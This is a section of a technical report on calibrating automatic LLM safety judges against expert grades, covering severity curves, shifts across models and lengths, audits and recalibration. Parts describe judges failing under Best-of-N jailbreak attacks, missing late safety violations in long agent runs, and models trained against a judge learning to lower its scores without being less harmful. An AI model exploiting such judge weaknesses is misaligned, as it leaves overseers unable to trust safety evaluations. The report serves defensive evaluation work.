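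Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall agreement, so the evaluator should also compare predictions with expert grades within bands of judge scores. For example, the model predicts that an expert will fail about a third of outputs that score 54.

The dependability index did not match the actual accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions when Zhu tested it at four pass marks. Like some other statistics, it appears to measure that accuracy without expert grades. The judge's decisions were right 90–96% of the time, but the index was only 0.52–0.74. Even for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors, it was only 0.54–0.68.

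### Whether one curve serves every kind of output

The model assumes that equally severe outputs get the same expected score whatever their topic, language or length. To test this, the evaluator can let each group have its own shift:

judge score = round(*g*(true severity) + group shift + judge noise)

Comparing judge scores among outputs with the same expert grade, without using the model, can produce a false alarm. Suppose two topics have the same spread of severity and the same curve, but average severity is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. Because of grader noise, outputs graded 4 have an average severity of about 3.5 in the first topic and 4 in the second. Their average judge scores are then 42 and 48, although the judge treats both topics alike.

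If the curve is a straight line, a simple calculation avoids the problem. The evaluator multiplies each grade by 12, subtracts the result from the judge's score and averages these differences over the group. Grader noise averages out, provided few scores lie at the ends of the scale. In a calibration set of 500, an evaluator can estimate the shift for a group of 50 outputs to within about 3.6 points either way. Smaller groups reveal only large shifts, and an evaluator who checks twenty groups should expect one to look unusual by chance.

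Length deserves particular attention when the judge reads agent trajectories, which are records of everything an AI agent did during a task. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 trajectories from four web agents as successful or not. When two experts labelled the same trajectory, they agreed 89.3% of the time. Ameur and colleagues report an earlier analysis of these data that split the trajectories into thirds by length. Sensitivity here is the share of truly successful trajectories that the judge recognized.

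| Judge | Shortest third | Longest third |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Length itself may not be the cause, because the longest third includes runs that reached a step limit, and long tasks differ from short ones in other ways too. Either way, a calibration curve fitted mostly to short trajectories would be wrong for long ones.

In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), judges' accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. They often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a long run of harmless turns. But *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell with length on only three of six datasets. Evaluators therefore have to measure how length affects accuracy on their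 own outputs.

*Know Thy Judge* found that changing only the style of a model's output could shift the error of common safety judges by up to 0.24.

*BabelJudge* (2026) offers a cheap preliminary test for groups with few expert grades. The test damages a good trajectory, for example by cutting it off halfway or corrupting a value the agent passes to a tool, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. A judge that fails in some language or task type is unsuitable there, but passing does not show where to set the thresholds.

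Fitting a separate curve for every combination of features soon leaves too little data for each curve. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 cells by length, task family and use of tools. With 600 expert labels, only 21% of the new trajectories fell in cells with at least five successes and five failures, and with 4,800 labels, only 80% did. Evaluators usually do better to let the curve shift for a few features that they have reason to suspect.

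### What carries over

When a developer releases a new model, its outputs will have a different distribution of severity. The curve and the two noise levels can stay the same if the judge errs alike on outputs of equal severity, whichever model wrote them. Other changes affect other parts of the method:

| What changes | What usually survives | What the evaluator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model | Noise levels and the experts' cut-offs | Severity distribution; check the curve |
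| Topics, languages or attacks | The experts' cut-offs | Severity distribution; check the curve and both noise levels |
| The judge's model, version or prompt | Expert grades, grader noise and severity distribution | Rescore the calibration set; refit the curve and judge noise |
| The rubric or the expert panel | The outputs themselves | Regrade and refit |

If the curve does carry over, the judge's scores alone are enough to work out the new model's severity distribution. Suppose 10,000 outputs from the new model have scores with a mean of 24 and a variance of 288. With the running example's curve and noise, severity then has a mean of 24 / 12 = 2 and a variance of (288 − 81) / 144 = 1.44. The new model's outputs are on average one grade less severe than the old model's, with the same spread.

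The evaluator also has to reweight DePalma and Craig's matching loss using the new distribution. Here this raises the best fail threshold only from about 54.5 to 55 and leaves the pass threshold close to 30, because the distribution affects the weights but not the comparison between judge and expert.

Thresholds move much further when a developer sets them by weighing how bad a false pass is against how bad a false fail is. In the new model, an output that scores 54 has a 13% chance of being a true fail, down from 25%, because severe outputs are rarer and a larger share of the high scores comes from noise. If a false pass is ten times as bad as a false fail, the threshold rises from 47 to 52.

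This recalculation assumes that the curve holds for the new model. If the judge scored everything from the new model 6 points too low, a true mean severity of 2.5 would also produce an average score of 24. Collecting more judge scores would not show whether the model is milder or the judge is underrating its harm.

### Do judges err alike on different models?

The evidence so far mostly suggests they don't. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three judges assess code changes by 35 AI agents on 250 programming tasks, with software tests as the reference. The judges often accepted changes that failed the tests, and on the same tasks their false-acceptance rates were 21–26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The pattern recurred in eight configurations that used different agent software.

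Li also tested correcting a new agent's results with error rates measured on the previous version. The average error in comparisons between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the correction made 59 of 60 comparisons worse. On AgentRewardBench, using one agent's error rates to correct another's results raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The coding judges barely separated good changes from bad ones, which magnifies any mistake in the correction, but this explains only part of the increase. In simulations of judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

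In one case, the cause was that GPT-6 Sol and the benchmark applied different standards. In customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the benchmark's own reward scored GPT-4o 9 points lower. Claude often called a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the written policy forbids but the reward doesn't penalize. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations.

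These results are less damaging to a severity curve than to fixed error rates. Li recorded outcomes only as success or failure. If strong agents' failures were closer to success, a judge would accept more of them even if its curve had not changed. Li tested a related idea, that judges accept failures more often on tasks that other agents solved. This was true on AgentRewardBench, but on the programming tasks judges accepted such failures less often. Nobody has yet tested whether a judge's curve stays fixed across models at equal severity, so the evaluator should treat this as an assumption to check.

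Some evidence also favours reusing calibration. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) calibrated two automatic verifiers on three AgentRewardBench agents and applied the result to the fourth. The calibrated probabilities of success were more accurate than the raw verdicts for every combination of verifier and left-out agent. The two findings are compatible because better predictions for individual trajectories can still leave an average error large enough to misorder two similar agents.

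### Judges under adversarial attack

Attacks on a model's safeguards severely test whether calibration carries over, because they produce unusual text and often search for whatever the judge will flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods against four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

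An automatic judge called StrongREJECT had already flagged all of these replies, but people rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 replies, half of them harmful. Their accuracy varied with the attack and the model. On replies to unmodified requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B.

Moving the threshold would not have helped. The study calculated the probability that one judge would score a harmful reply higher than a harmless one. Random scores would give 0.5, and on Llama's replies the judge's result was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. This corresponds to an almost flat curve in the errors-in-variables model.

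However, these figures do not describe ordinary use, because the study kept only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged and so removed the obvious refusals that judges classify easily. The study also cannot show how often judges miss harm, since nobody rated the replies that StrongREJECT passed. It supports the narrower conclusion that agreement on a standard test set is a poor guide to accuracy on replies that an attack has selected.

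In the running example, an output with a severity of 2 has an expected score of 24, and noise pushes it above 54 only about once in 2,300 times. Best-of-N, an attack in the study, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. If all 10,000 replies had a severity of 2 and independent noise, the judge would have about a 99% chance of flagging at least one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after the study multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. An evaluator who reports the worst of many attempts should therefore have experts grade the flagged reply.

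### The bias from carrying error rates over

Ameur and colleagues derive exactly how wrong a corrected failure rate becomes when the evaluator applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with old error rates:

bias = [failure rate × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − failure rate) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge's sensitivity was 0.80 and its specificity 0.95 on the old model, and 10% of the new model's outputs fail. If sensitivity drops to 0.60 on the new model, the bias is 0.10 × (−0.20) / 0.75, or −2.7 percentage points, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 7.3%. If specificity also drops, to 0.92, that adds 3.6 points, and the reported rate is 10.9%. This is close to the true 10% because the two errors mostly cancel, so a plausible rate does not prove that the calibration still holds.

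Ameur and colleagues measured the damage in a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents whose trajectories differed. The correction used the exact error rates for the calibration data, so sampling error in the calibration set did not contribute. The largest bias was 0.245 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the method ranked the four agents correctly in none of 250 repetitions.

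When experts also graded a random sample of each agent's own trajectories, the largest bias fell below 0.003, and the intervals contained the true rate 94–95% of the time. The estimate starts from a prediction for every output and corrects it with the audited ones:

estimated rate = average of [prediction + (expert verdict − prediction) / sampling probability]

The verdict is 1 for a fail and 0 otherwise, and the second term is zero for outputs that no expert graded. This estimator is a form of prediction-powered inference that allows for unequal sampling probabilities. It is unbiased if the evaluator knows those probabilities and makes each prediction without using that output's own grade.

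### A worked audit

Suppose the developer from the running example has scored 10,000 outputs of the new model and can afford about 400 expert grades. Ameur and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of grades, the best sampling probability is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted chance that the expert fails the output, with a minimum probability so that every output can be chosen. This favours outputs whose verdict is uncertain, which are mostly those near the fail threshold. The evaluator roughly follows this rule but samples extra low-scoring outputs to look for harm that the judge missed completely.

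| Judge score | Outputs | Sampling probability | Graded | Fails predicted in sample | Fails found | Estimated fails overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 6,400 | 1 in 40 | 160 | 0.3 | 1 | 40 |
| 30–44 | 2,500 | 1 in 20 | 125 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| 45–62 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 19 | 29 | 290 |
| 63 or more | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 | 11 | 14 | 70 |

Predictions from the old curve and the new severity distribution imply that a single expert would fail 3.6% of all outputs. The audit estimate is 600 out of 10,000, or 6.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.3% to 7.7%. A simple random sample of the same size would have given a margin of error of 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.7.

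The old prediction lies outside the interval, and experts found more fails than expected in every band. This would happen if the judge scored the new model's outputs lower at every severity. A curve 4 points lower predicts about 1, 9, 30 and 14 fails in the four samples, very close to the experts' counts. On that curve, the judge's expected score at the fail boundary is 50 instead of 54. With the old threshold, the judge would fail an output of severity 5 only 59% of the time, compared with 75% for the old model.

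The audited failure rate is consistent with a shift of about 1 to 6 points. Refitting the model to the full grades, not just the fail verdicts, would narrow this range. The evaluator has to include the sampling probabilities in the fit and can then recalculate the thresholds from the new curve. If the excess fails had all come from low scores instead, a uniform shift would not have fitted, and the evaluator would have had to look for a kind of harm that the judge misses.

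*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, used a smaller audit of this kind. The developers could see the first set of human labels while building their judge, so an expert labelled 100 new trajectories, 50 flagged by the judge and 50 not. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the unflagged trajectories. After reweighting, specificity was 90.5%. The paper reports a sensitivity of 100%, but finding no violations in 50 unflagged trajectories is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6% among all unflagged trajectories.

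To compare two models, an evaluator should have experts grade both models' outputs on the same tasks. Li found that adding the judge's scores to 80 such pairs narrowed the interval by only 5% on the programming tasks and 13% on AgentRewardBench. Intervals from 20 pairs were too narrow, and Li suggests 40 as a rough minimum.

The evaluator should also fix the size of the audit in advance. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals, when checked after every output, contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of runs. An evaluator who wants to stop early needs a confidence sequence, a wider interval that stays valid however often it is checked.

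### When to recalibrate

Changing the judge requires the least new work, because the expert grades remain valid. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. In the running example, rescoring 500 calibration outputs would reveal an average shift as small as just over 1 point. The evaluator should refit the curve even if the average is unchanged, since the new judge may score mild outputs higher and severe ones lower.

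A replacement judge needs new thresholds even if it uses the same scale. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) applied a cut-off of 0.5 to different judges of web-agent trajectories. Language-model judges recognized 35–65% of the successful trajectories, while Kev-4B, a smaller model that specializes in such decisions, recognized 88%.

A provider can change a judge without notice, so the evaluator should also rerun the fixed set of outputs on a schedule. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls such outputs anchors. The outputs and their human labels never change, so any change in the scores must come from the judge. For the same reason, rerunning the anchors cannot show that the judge misgrades a new model's outputs. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users or policies have changed.

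A workable routine combines the two kinds of check:

1. If the judge, its prompt or its settings have changed, rescore the calibration set and refit the curve and judge noise.
2. If the rubric or the panel has changed, have the new panel regrade a random part of the calibration set, and regrade the rest if the grades have shifted.
3. For each new model, estimate the severity distribution from the judge's scores and recalculate the thresholds.
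4. Before relying on the new thresholds, run a random audit and compare the fails in each band with the predictions.
5. If the predictions fail, refit the curve with the new grades. Until then, send outputs near the thresholds to experts.

Step 4 should continue after release if new kinds of use keep appearing. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that has people review about 300 items a week, spread across the judge's possible decisions and weighted towards new material. The service recalibrates the judge if it falls outside a band that reflects how much people disagree with each other. The judge stayed inside the band throughout a large online trial, but the reviewers found gaps in the rubric that had not shown up in the agreement figures.

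### Models trained against the judge

A developer who uses the judge's scores as a training signal should not assume that any earlier curve still holds. Training rewards less harmful outputs, but also outputs whose harm the judge underrates. Li describes earlier research in which optimizing a model against a fixed automatic score eventually made it worse by the intended standard while the score kept rising.

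Even simple selection has this effect. Suppose a model writes ten equally severe replies to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the lowest judge score. With 9 points of run noise and 6 points of persistent error, the chosen reply's score is about 17 points too low on average. Running the judge again on the chosen reply removes most of this error, but about 5 points remain because selection favours replies that the judge consistently underrates. The expected score at the fail boundary therefore drops from 54 to about 49. Training can repeat this selection many thousands of times and teach the model to produce the features that lower the score.

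The developer should therefore use different judges for training and evaluation, preferably from different model families. This is only a partial safeguard, because judges share many of the same errors. Each model trained this way also needs a fresh expert audit, in which experts grade more of the lowest-scoring outputs than usual. Training has pushed these outputs below the thresholds, and the judge's scores cannot show which of them are really harmless.
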